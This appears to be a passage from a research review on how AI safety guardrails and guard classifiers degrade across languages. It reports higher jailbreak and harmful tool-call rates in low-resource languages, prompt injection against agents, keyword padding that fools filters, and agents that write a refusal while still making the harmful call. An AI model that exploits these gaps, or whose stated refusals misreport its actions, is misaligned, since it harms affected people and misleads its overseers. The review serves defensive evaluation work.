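More recent tests show a less consistent pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the MultiJail prompts to test 61 model configurations in English and the same nine languages. The configurations came from 16 models in five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), and most of the models were run at four randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers.

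English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, namely all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so the finding that 22 of 61 were least safe in English is weaker evidence than it seems. With one configuration counted per model, English was the least safe language for six of 16 models. Zhang and colleagues also tried a second set of prompts, and 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. This second group included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the first, so which models are least safe in English seems to depend partly on the prompts.

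Grok's unsafe rate was six to nine percentage points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages, and Zhang and colleagues don't know why. Failure to understand the requests could have made Grok look safer in other languages, but they found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers, and the six-to-nine-point difference remained after they corrected for these.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

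An unsafe answer in Swahili might come from a generally weak model, a difficult prompt, or something about Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the model is the student, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

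P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it measures | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | General robustness | Model |
| *δ* | Extra strength or weakness in one language | Model and language |
| *β* | Difficulty of answering the prompt safely in English | Prompt |
| *γ* | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt | Language |
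| *τ* | Further difficulty of one prompt in one language | Prompt and language |
| *α* | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

Suppose *α* is 1, *θ* is 2 and *β* is 0. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili has a *γ* of 0.5, the probability falls to 82%. If this prompt also has a *τ* of 1 in Swahili, it falls to 62%. If the model is also unusually weak in Swahili, with a *δ* of −0.5, it falls to 50%. These numbers are invented to show how several modest effects can add up to a large one.

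A high *γ* for Swahili or a high *τ* for every Swahili prompt could explain the same data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and used them as fixed points. They also kept each *τ* close to zero unless the data strongly supported a larger value. In simulations, this selection method usually worked well, but it did worse than random selection when half of the prompts became harder.

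The estimates suggest that Grok's non-reasoning configurations were the least robust overall, and slightly safer in other languages than in English. The largest values of *τ* tended to be for physical crimes such as theft, while discrimination had lower values. A model can therefore do well on average in Swahili and still handle certain Swahili requests badly. But *τ* includes everything the other terms don't explain, such as translation mistakes and cultural differences, so a high value doesn't identify a cause.

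### Refusal signals inside small models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied open models that are small by current standards, with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They mainly measured the models' internal activity, because automated grading of answers is unreliable in these languages.

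Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's internal state. Oppong and colleagues estimated this direction by taking the average state for harmful English prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Call the result *r*ₑ. They then calculated the same difference, *r*ₗ, for each African language. The share of the English signal that remains is

retained signal = (*r*ₑ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑ · *r*ₑ) × 100%.

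A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language move the model's state as far along the English refusal direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move it along that direction, and a negative value means they move it the opposite way.

In the main results for three models in four languages, 11 of the 12 combinations retained less than 10%. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. For directly translated prompts, six were negative. On average, the models assigned a probability of only about 1% to the standard refusals that Oppong and colleagues looked for.

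That 1% reflects poor text generation as well as any loss of safety. The models often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced broken Amharic script, all of which make a standard refusal less likely. The internal measurements are correlations, so they don't prove that the missing signal caused the failures. In one example, however, Mistral evidently understood a harmful request and complied in fluent Swahili, which suggests a safety problem.

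These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested only commercial services. A company can give a large model safety training in many languages, while Oppong and colleagues note that models of the size they tested generally have no explicit safety training in African languages.

### Refusing and failing to understand

A model with a weak grasp of a language can refuse almost none of the prompts in it or almost all of them. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused a significant share of the English prompts but none of the Yoruba ones. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. When measured harm in Yoruba was low, it was often because the models understood the language poorly.

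By contrast, the untrained base model in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. An automated judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It often didn't engage with the Hausa text.

A model's failure to understand a language prevents some harm, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. It also blocks ordinary requests, and this protection may disappear when a developer improves the model's Hausa without adding safety training in Hausa. A model can understand a language well and still be safe. In the Yoruba study, Gemini 2.0 Flash had high comprehension and a low rate of successful attacks in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

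### Whether the agent makes the call

The studies above tested how models respond in text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how the language of a harmful request affects whether a model calls a tool. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request included a web address, and the model could fetch the page or decline. The page, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool's description stayed in English.

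On average, the models called the tool for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. The average rose for every model, but by very different amounts. The table groups the models by size and by whether anyone can download them.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
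| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the closed models, fetched the page for 21.3% of requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell slightly in Chinese and Hindi, from 49.2% to 44.1%.

To check whether the models used tools more often outside English for any request, Nawal and colleagues also asked them to summarise the same pages, which is harmless. The four closed models fetched the page for about 95% of these requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 percentage points to 22.0, so these models were much less selective in Igbo.

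The supplied address could have encouraged the models to use the tool, so Nawal and colleagues also tested the four closed models without it, telling them to consult the web. These models called the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages. In a further test with an address, translating the system prompt and tool descriptions raised the rate by another 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points. A company that translates its tool descriptions should therefore test refusals again.

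Fetching a web page is usually harmless in itself, and the model can still refuse after reading the page. But in the closed models, the share of these calls that ended in a harmful answer also rose, from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages. In the smallest models, this share fell from 64.3% to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages.

That fall seems to come from the models' trouble with the languages rather than from caution. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to state the goal of each request in English. The smallest models could do so for 99.2% of the English requests, but for only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. In a separate test, the researchers required answers in Igbo or Swahili and used a model to sort the smallest models' harmless answers. Only 17.9% were real refusals, while 79.2% either cited the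 language as the problem or were unusable.

A model can be less likely to refuse harmful requests in some languages, and a filter can also miss calls because of the language of the tool's name. The next table shows how many harmful requests would lead to a completed call, using the average calling rates from the Singapore study and the invented recall figures from earlier (75% for English tool names and 10% for Spanish ones).

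| Language of the request | English tool name | Spanish tool name |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 12% | 42% |
| Another language | 17% | 61% |

For the first cell, the model makes a call for 46.9% of requests and the filter misses a quarter of those calls. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently and that models refuse deletions about as often as they refuse to fetch pages, though they may well refuse deletions more often. In this example, the tool's name matters more than the user's language, but the risk is greatest when both checks are weak.

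### A smaller and less regular effect in workplace requests

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) found smaller language effects in most of the models they tested. They wrote 108 clearly harmful workplace requests in Portuguese, such as setting a recruitment filter to exclude women, and translated them into English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They ran 194,400 trials on 30 models with 21 simulated tools, varying the social pressure in the request and the system prompt.

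Bonás and colleagues gave the tools neutral names because a model could refuse a name such as `commit_fraud` on the wording alone. `process_candidate`, for example, could filter applicants lawfully by qualifications or unlawfully by sex. As with `execute_sql`, a filter on tool names couldn't distinguish lawful calls from unlawful ones.

Only one of the two system prompts told the model to consider requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. For each language, the table shows how many models took harmful actions more often than in English, less often, or equally often.

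| Language | With safety instructions: more / less / equal | Without them: more / less / equal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 18 / 8 / 4 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 13 / 11 / 6 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 22 / 4 / 4 |
| Chinese | 7 / 9 / 14 | 19 / 7 / 4 |

With safety instructions, the increase was statistically significant in Hindi and Portuguese. Without them, it was significant in Hindi and Spanish, though the Hindi result lost significance when the researchers used only the 102 scenarios with complete data. The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 8B with safety instructions, which acted harmfully in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi trials.

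For the models as a group, the system prompt affected the harmful-action rate more than language did. Across all models and languages, the rate was 2.76% with safety instructions and 13.64% without them. Such instructions are easy to add, but they didn't protect Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi.

Some models may have avoided harmful actions because they couldn't use the tools properly. To test this, Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same operations, and the models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate trials and took no harmful action in trials of the matching harmful requests.

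### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can write that it refuses and make the harmful tool call anyway. Bonás and colleagues looked at 16,822 cases in which a model called a tool that could change something and filled in at least one meaningful argument. In 8.57% of these, a harmful call came with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

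These cases make up less than 1% of all trials, because models made no such call in most of them. The share ranged from zero for several models to 50.37% for Llama 4 Scout. By language, it ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Chinese.

The exact rate is uncertain because a language model sorted the cases and made mistakes. In a check of 83 Portuguese examples, only two thirds of those it put in this category belonged there, and it missed others that did. Adjusting for both kinds of error gives an estimate of 12.89%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 24%. When the researchers replayed the calls on a simulated company's records, 69% of the calls that came with a refusal changed something.

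A companion study from Singapore, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), found the same behaviour more often in English. When the seven small open models it tested fetched a page for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. If the tool only reads a page, the harm is limited because the model can still withhold the answer, but a refusal comes too late if the tool has deleted records. Anyone testing an agent therefore needs to record its tool calls as well as its text.

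### Attacks on agents in twelve languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in English and eleven other languages, including Spanish, German, Hindi and Arabic. Its security tasks came from an existing collection of attacks on agents that use tools. Attacks on agents running GPT-5-mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% of the time on average in the other languages.

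Translating all inputs into English reduced the second figure to 40.4%, which closed about half of the gap. Letting the agent decide whether to translate reduced it to 43.3%. Translation might therefore be a useful extra step for an agent with users in many countries, but the user's language still matters.

Hofman and colleagues found that language had a much smaller effect in coding and mathematics, where most of the input was code or formulas that stayed the same, than in tasks with more translated text. For the security tasks, it isn't clear how much of the attack was in another language. They write in one passage that the adversarial prompts were left unchanged, but in another they attribute the failures to direct translations of those prompts.

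### Translation errors and automated judges

Poor translations can distort all of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 MultiJail prompts that human translators had put into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the raters found notable problems in 11%. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. A model that answers the harmless version may then be marked unsafe, as if it had answered the original request.

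However, translation errors don't explain most of the differences. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. In the Singapore study, when Nawal and colleagues limited their Igbo analysis to translations that passed their strictest check, the increase in tool use only fell from 27.5 to 23.3 percentage points. That check was automated, though, because they couldn't find suitable native speakers. Lumen-bench was originally written in Portuguese, so errors in translating into Portuguese can't explain the higher rate in that language.

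Automated judges are another source of error. Zhang and colleagues graded answers with GPT-5.2, which agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2% and 96.6% of a sample. Agreement can be much lower in languages that models handle poorly. *TukaBench* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority view of three native speakers in six African languages. For answers from Grok 3, one judge agreed with the majority 47.8% of the time in Yoruba and 70.5% in Swahili.

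Software can count tool calls, so the rise in tool use in the Singapore study doesn't depend on a judge of this kind and is firmer evidence than the study's harm rates. A company testing its own agent in Spanish or Igbo can likewise count attempted deletions directly, then ask a speaker of the language to read a sample of the refusals.

### How current the tested models are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all released newer models than the ones in these tests. GPT-4 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are now mainly of historical interest. The closed models in the Singapore study (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and GPT-5-mini, which Hofman and colleagues used, are also no longer current. Old open models such as Llama 3.1 8B can stay in use longer, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it.

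In Lumen-bench, the newest closed models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no substantive calls that could change something in response to harmful requests in any of the five languages. Neither did the older Claude Haiku 4.5. These results show no language gap, but the test had only 108 basic scenarios. If we treat those as a random sample of similar requests, a model with zero failures in a language could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%. The test also didn't include Igbo, Lao or Haitian Creole, where some of the older closed models in the Singapore study had their largest increases.

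## How well safety classifiers read other languages

A separate guard model can catch harmful requests that the agent's own model fails to refuse. It classifies text by meaning, so in principle it can recognise "purge" or "borrar" as a deletion even if nobody has listed those words, but guards' performance varies widely between languages. Researchers have tested guards mostly on user requests and model replies, and far less on tool calls.

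### Three ways to judge meaning

The simplest method compares a new text with examples. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and aims to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built such a filter for a Japanese chatbot about export controls. They embedded 86 relevant questions and averaged the vectors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ to find their centre, or centroid:

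*C* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*.

The filter then calculates the cosine similarity between the centroid and the vector *q* of a new question, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

*S*(*q*, *C*) = (*q* · *C*) / (|*q*| |*C*|).

If the similarity is below a threshold, the filter refuses the question as off-topic. A filter for deletions would instead block any text that is too similar to examples of deletions.

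This example uses two numbers per embedding, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose an embedding model places "delete the record" at (4, 1) and "erase the file" at (2, 1). Their centroid is (3, 1). With a threshold of 0.80, the filter would treat three new requests as follows.

| Request | Vector | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| "Borra el registro" ("delete the record") | (3, 2) | 0.96 | Blocked |
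| "List the records" | (1, 3) | 0.60 | Allowed |
| A deletion in a language the model handles poorly | (1, 2) | 0.71 | Allowed |

The filter has only English examples, but it still catches the Spanish request. It misses the last deletion because the embedding model put that request in the wrong part of the embedding space.

Developers build a fine-tuned classifier by taking a model that already handles several languages and training it further on thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe. In small classifiers, a final layer turns the model's internal vector for a text into a probability that the text is harmful. Larger guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to write a verdict. The labels determine what counts as harmful, so a company with different rules may need to retrain the classifier.

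A language model can also judge a text against a policy written in its prompt, such as "Flag any request to delete customer records, except test accounts." The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to do this, though ordinary chat models can do it too. The model has to understand both the policy and the text, which may be in different languages.

### When translations have similar vectors

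Multilingual models can apply what they learn in one language to another, partly because related languages share scripts and pieces of words. Bansal and Mishra (2025) studied this in *CREST* using XLM-R, a model trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all these languages, averaged the vectors for each language, and grouped the averages into eight clusters. One cluster held 15 languages from the Indian subcontinent, including Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi.

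Using the Latin alphabet doesn't guarantee that a classifier will handle a language well. Icelandic uses it, but the larger version of Bansal and Mishra's classifier did worse on Icelandic than on any of the other ten low-resource languages they tested. They attribute this to Icelandic's many word forms, which XLM-R splits into small fragments.

An embedding model can score a faithful translation as very different from the original. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, with translations that language professionals had checked. The average embedding similarity was 0.73 for Malay and 0.67 for Chinese, but only 0.31 for Tamil. The embedding model apparently handled Tamil badly, and poor translation probably wasn't the cause. When GPT-4o mini translated Singlish texts into Tamil and back, the results had a similarity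 of 0.81 to the originals, which suggests that much of the meaning survived. A filter with one similarity threshold for every language could therefore miss most Tamil requests.

Rzepka and colleagues tested their Japanese filter on 34 off-topic questions in English. With the centroid method, it refused 79% to 100% of them, depending on the embedding model. These refusals are weak evidence that the models capture meaning shared between the two languages, because a filter that found all English text unfamiliar would also refuse every question. One of the embedding models that reached 100% was Japanese-only. A better test would include on-topic questions in English, which the filter should accept.

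### What an F1 score measures

Most studies of guard models report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The keyword filter in the first section's table of errors, with 75% recall and 23% precision, has an F1 of 36%.

F1 depends heavily on the share of harmful texts in the test. If that share is *p*, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is 67% when half the texts are harmful and 100% when all are. A guard that would be unusable in practice can therefore have a high F1.

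### Training in several languages

Training on several languages can remove most of the gap between English and other widely used languages. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA built Nemotron Safety Guard v3 from an English dataset. The team adapted culturally specific prompts, for example by replacing a US Social Security card with an Indian Aadhaar card, and then translated the data into eight languages. They translated each text back into English and discarded it if an English guard model classified it differently from the original, in order to remove translations that had changed the meaning.

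The next table gives the average F1 for each language group on the prompts in their own test set. PolyGuard is another multilingual guard, trained on 17 languages.

| Guard | English | German, Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NVIDIA's earlier English-only guard | 86% | 66% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 73% | 70% |
| PolyGuard | 86% | 86% | 84% |
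| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 87% | 85% | 85% |

The English-only guard and Nemotron v3 are built on the same underlying model, so the extra data probably explains most of the improvement. It's harder to say which multilingual guard is better. Nemotron v3 was slightly ahead on NVIDIA's prompts, while PolyGuard led by 85% to 79% on the prompts its own developers collected.

A guard may not need many training languages to do well in others. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of a guard on two to twelve languages and tested them on 17. Average F1 on their prompts rose from 79% with two languages to 84% with four, but only to 85% with twelve. The test languages included Czech, Korean and Hebrew, which have plenty of digital text, so this doesn't show that four languages are enough to cover Igbo or Quechua.

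Bansal and Mishra trained CREST on 13 languages and intended it for 100. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, expecting the training to carry over to related ones. The larger version averaged 86% on six tests in English. In 11 low-resource languages that weren't in its safety training, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, it averaged between 83% and 86%.

Training directly on a low-resource language added little. A version trained only on Hindi scored 84% in Assamese, compared with 85% for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. This could save developers a lot of work, although it succeeded in 11 languages and most of the 100 are still untested.

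The tests may also have been easier than real use. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both the training data and the non-English tests, so CREST may have learned to recognise translated English better than ordinary speech. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset collected with local norms in mind, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of only 57%, below the smaller version's 69%.

### Gaps in newer tests

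Guards trained without labelled examples in other languages remain uneven across languages. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages. All five seem to have learned from labelled examples in English only. IBM's Granite Guardian was the most consistent, but its smaller version still missed some requests in other languages after catching them in English. For example, it flagged the English version of a question about causing a train crash but judged the Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese versions safe.

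Chua and colleagues found much larger differences with RabakBench, their set of 1,341 texts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tested 13 guards, including these five.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
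| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 82% | 87% | 82% | 77% |

An F1 near zero means the guard caught almost nothing. Chua and colleagues tested every system with its default settings, which may explain AWS's result, and a customer might get better results by changing them. Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil, so the amount of text each language has is not enough to predict which languages a guard will handle best.

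The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because about 77% of the texts in RabakBench are unsafe. A guard that flagged every text would get an F1 of 87%, above the best guard's average of 82%. The test is good for finding guards that miss harmful texts, but it gives little information about how many harmless texts they flag.

African languages are harder for most guards. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions written by experts such as doctors, teachers and lawyers in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. The researchers then translated the material into ten languages and tested 15 models.

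| Model | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (8B) | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99% | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98% | 83% | 81% |

PolyGuard and Nemotron v3 use fixed categories of harm, so some of their errors may come from rules they weren't trained to apply. That can't explain why Nemotron v3 lost 20 points between English and the African languages. Error rates also differed among the African languages, averaging 24% in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi, when everything was in the local language.

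Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English. An operator whose users write in Yoruba could try an English policy before paying for a translation. But bad translations of the policies may explain some of the difference. Before Abdullahi and colleagues removed poor translations, the Igbo policies scored only 43 out of 100 on an automated quality check, compared with 92 for the Igbo conversations.

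*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these tests, gives a similar result. It contains two harmless and two harmful prompts for each local scenario, in ten African languages. Its score averages the F1 for safe prompts and the F1 for unsafe ones, so a guard that flagged everything would get about 33%. Nearly half of the specialised guards scored 53% or less. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose open model adapted to African languages, scored 91%. The commercial services also generally scored well, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

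Joshi and colleagues had found the opposite, with their guard slightly outperforming general-purpose models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. This is probably because their test used the same languages and definition of harm as their training data. A specialised guard can be very good at the task it was trained on, but a large general model handles an unfamiliar language or policy better.

Further training can also improve how specialised guards perform in African languages. Azime and colleagues trained a small, 270-million-parameter classifier on their data and found it competitive with much larger models, though it still did better in English than in the African languages.

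### One policy in two languages

A guard can give a different verdict on the same text when its policy is written in another language. Pakzad and Nissani tested this for Mozilla in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, using questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask a chatbot. They wrote 30 scenarios in English and Farsi, collected answers from three language models, and had three guards check each answer against an English policy and its Farsi translation.

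Scores from one guard, Glider, differed by two points or more on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge's scores differed by two points or more in at most 3% of cases.

FlowJudge was consistent partly because it was lenient. It gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while a Farsi-speaking human evaluator gave them 3.6. The guards also gave made-up reasons for their verdicts, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. For example, Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that didn't appear in it. Operators therefore can't treat a plausible explanation as proof that the guard read the text correctly.

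These rates are rough because they are based on only 30 scenarios and one human evaluator. Glider and FlowJudge also ran only once, so random variation may explain some of their differences.

### Trigger words and dialect

A classifier meant to judge meaning can still react to individual words. Suppose "kill" appears in 90 harmful training examples and 10 harmless ones. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of harm will be right on 90% of those examples, so training does little to discourage this shortcut. In an IT department, where people mostly "kill" frozen programs, the same shortcut would cause constant false alarms.

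XSTest was designed to expose guards that flag harmless prompts. The original English version has 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones. Flagging everything in a set with that mix would give an F1 of 62%. Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 67% for the smaller version of CREST and 70% for the larger one across the available languages, so both seem to have done only slightly better than a guard that flags everything. The same models scored above 90% on MultiJail, but its prompts are all labelled harmful.

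Dialect adds another difficulty, because a guard may take a figure of speech literally. Singlish speakers express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks. Human annotators understood this, but Chua and colleagues found that most guards flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm. The word list that removed so many pages in African American English had a similar effect, but its creators could at least see which word was responsible.

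A guard can also raise more false alarms in languages it handles poorly. Vajjala found that both versions of Granite Guardian identified harmful prompts more accurately than safe ones, and the difference was much larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Azime and colleagues found that in African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards they tested tended to flag harmless ones.

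Added keywords can also make a filter accept a question it should refuse. Rzepka and colleagues added random export-control terms to unrelated questions. With the strongest embedding model, a trained classifier refused 98% of the questions when each had one added term, but only 51% when each had five. The centroid filter using the same embeddings still refused at least 99%. With a different embedding model, the centroid filter's refusal rate fell from 55% to 9%, so the centroid method alone doesn't prevent this problem.

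Paired examples are a more direct remedy. The paired AfriGuard prompts share a local setting and differ only in intention, so topic words do little to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A company could write similar pairs for its own guard, such as a request to delete a customer's only record and a request to delete a duplicate.

### Translating into English first

Since many guards work best in English, an operator could translate every text into English before checking it. The best direct evidence for this comes from Bansal and Mishra, who tested guards on IndicSafe, a dataset in Indian languages, in the original and in English translation. The larger version of CREST, a multilingual guard, scored 82% on the originals and 85% on the translations. WalledGuard, a small guard made only for English, scored 88% on the translations. For these languages, translation plus an English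 guard may work better than a multilingual guard alone.

The gain was small for CREST and might be larger for a guard with no multilingual training, but it depends on the quality of the translation. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which "How do I pick a lock?" becomes "How do I open the lock?" after translation into Hindi and back. The second question is harmless, so a perfect English guard would let it through. Chua and colleagues warn that standard translation systems may soften abusive language or misunderstand local slang, and some language models refuse to translate harmful text.

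Translation is least reliable for the languages where operators need it most. Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop Tumbuka, spoken in Malawi, because its machine translations scored close to zero on their quality check. They translated from English, and quality may differ in the other direction, but a language with so little training text is unlikely to translate well either way. Translation also won't help much with identifiers such as LVORM, because translation systems aren't designed to interpret abbreviations from a company's database.

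Translation also takes time. If translating a text takes 0.4 seconds and the agent waits for 200 checks during a task, translating every text adds 80 seconds. If only a fifth of the texts are in other languages and the system translates just those, the delay falls to 16 seconds, but the system then has to identify each text's language correctly, which is difficult with short texts. Translation services also charge fees, and a company may not want to send customers' messages to another supplier.

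A more cautious design checks both the original and the translation and flags the text if either check finds a problem. If each check catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the combination catches 96% of harmful texts and wrongly flags nearly 10% of harmless ones. Real errors will overlap, so the combination would probably catch less than 96%. For an agent whose mistakes are hard to undo, the extra false alarms might be worth it.

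### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most multilingual safety tests contain at least some translated or artificial text. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers wrote all the data in only eight of the 37. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that measured general ability. A guard's good average across "multilingual" tests may therefore be very weak evidence of how well it works in Wolof or Quechua.

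Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 18 on qualities such as native data, local categories of harm and separate results for each language. RabakBench and RTP-LX (a set of toxic and harmless prompts) scored highest, with 14 each. The scores are approximate, because a second reviewer who rescored 12 benchmarks gave the same mark on only 51% of the items, though 92% were within one point. Despite its high score, RabakBench still has the problem that most of its texts are unsafe.

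Some benchmark labels are doubtful. Vajjala found that MultiJail labels "Who are the people getting married?" and "How do you feel about old people?" as harmful prompts. A guard that allows these prompts is probably right, but the benchmark counts each as a miss.

Mislabelled prompts may also exaggerate the gap between languages. On XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages, Joshi and colleagues report that Nemotron v3 caught 81% of harmful prompts in English but only 47% to 50% in six other languages. Their recall and F1 figures imply a precision of 72% in English and 100% in all the others. A guard is very unlikely to raise many false alarms in English and none elsewhere, so probably only the English set includes prompts labelled harmless. If the translations of those prompts are labelled harmful, much of the apparent gap could come from the labels.

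Even a sound F1 score doesn't apply directly to a working system, because harmful texts are usually much rarer there than in the test set, which lowers precision, as it does for the keyword filter. Before relying on a guard in Spanish or Hausa, a company should have speakers of the language write harmless and harmful examples based on its own work, then use them to measure recall and the false-positive rate separately.

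## Whether classifiers of agent actions depend on names and language

Most multilingual tests of guard models measure how well they judge a piece of text, such as a user's question. A guard for an agent has to judge an action, usually with more context. If the agent proposes a call to `borrar_registro` ("delete record"), the guard can compare the call with the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the tool's description. This context could make the Spanish name matter less, but it also gives the guard more text it could misinterpret.

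### What a guard receives at each step

A step-level guard judges each tool call before it runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built one called TS-Guard. It takes three inputs: the user's request *u*, the history *H* of the agent's earlier thoughts, calls and results, and the proposed action *a*. It writes a short analysis *r* and judges whether the request is harmful (*h*), whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party (*v*), and whether the action itself is safe (*y*). In symbols, it models

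P(*y*, *v*, *h*, *r* | *a*, *H*, *u*).

The usual third-party attack is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page, email or file for the agent to find.

In the example company's Madrid office, a guard might receive the following.

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| User's request | "Borra las cuentas de prueba" ("Delete the test accounts") |
| History | The agent searched the customer table and found 12 accounts marked as tests |
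| Proposed action | `borrar_registro`, with the numbers of those 12 accounts |
| Tool definition | "Permanently removes a customer record" |

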